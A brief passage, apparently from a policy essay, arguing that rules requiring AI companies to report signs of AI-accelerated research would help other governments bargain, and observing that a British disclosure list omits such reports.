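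Disclosure may matter more to B and C at first. If companies had to report signs that AI was speeding up their research, other governments would have a better chance of bargaining while they still had something to offer or withhold. The British list does not include such reports, and a company could disclose every accident without revealing its lead.
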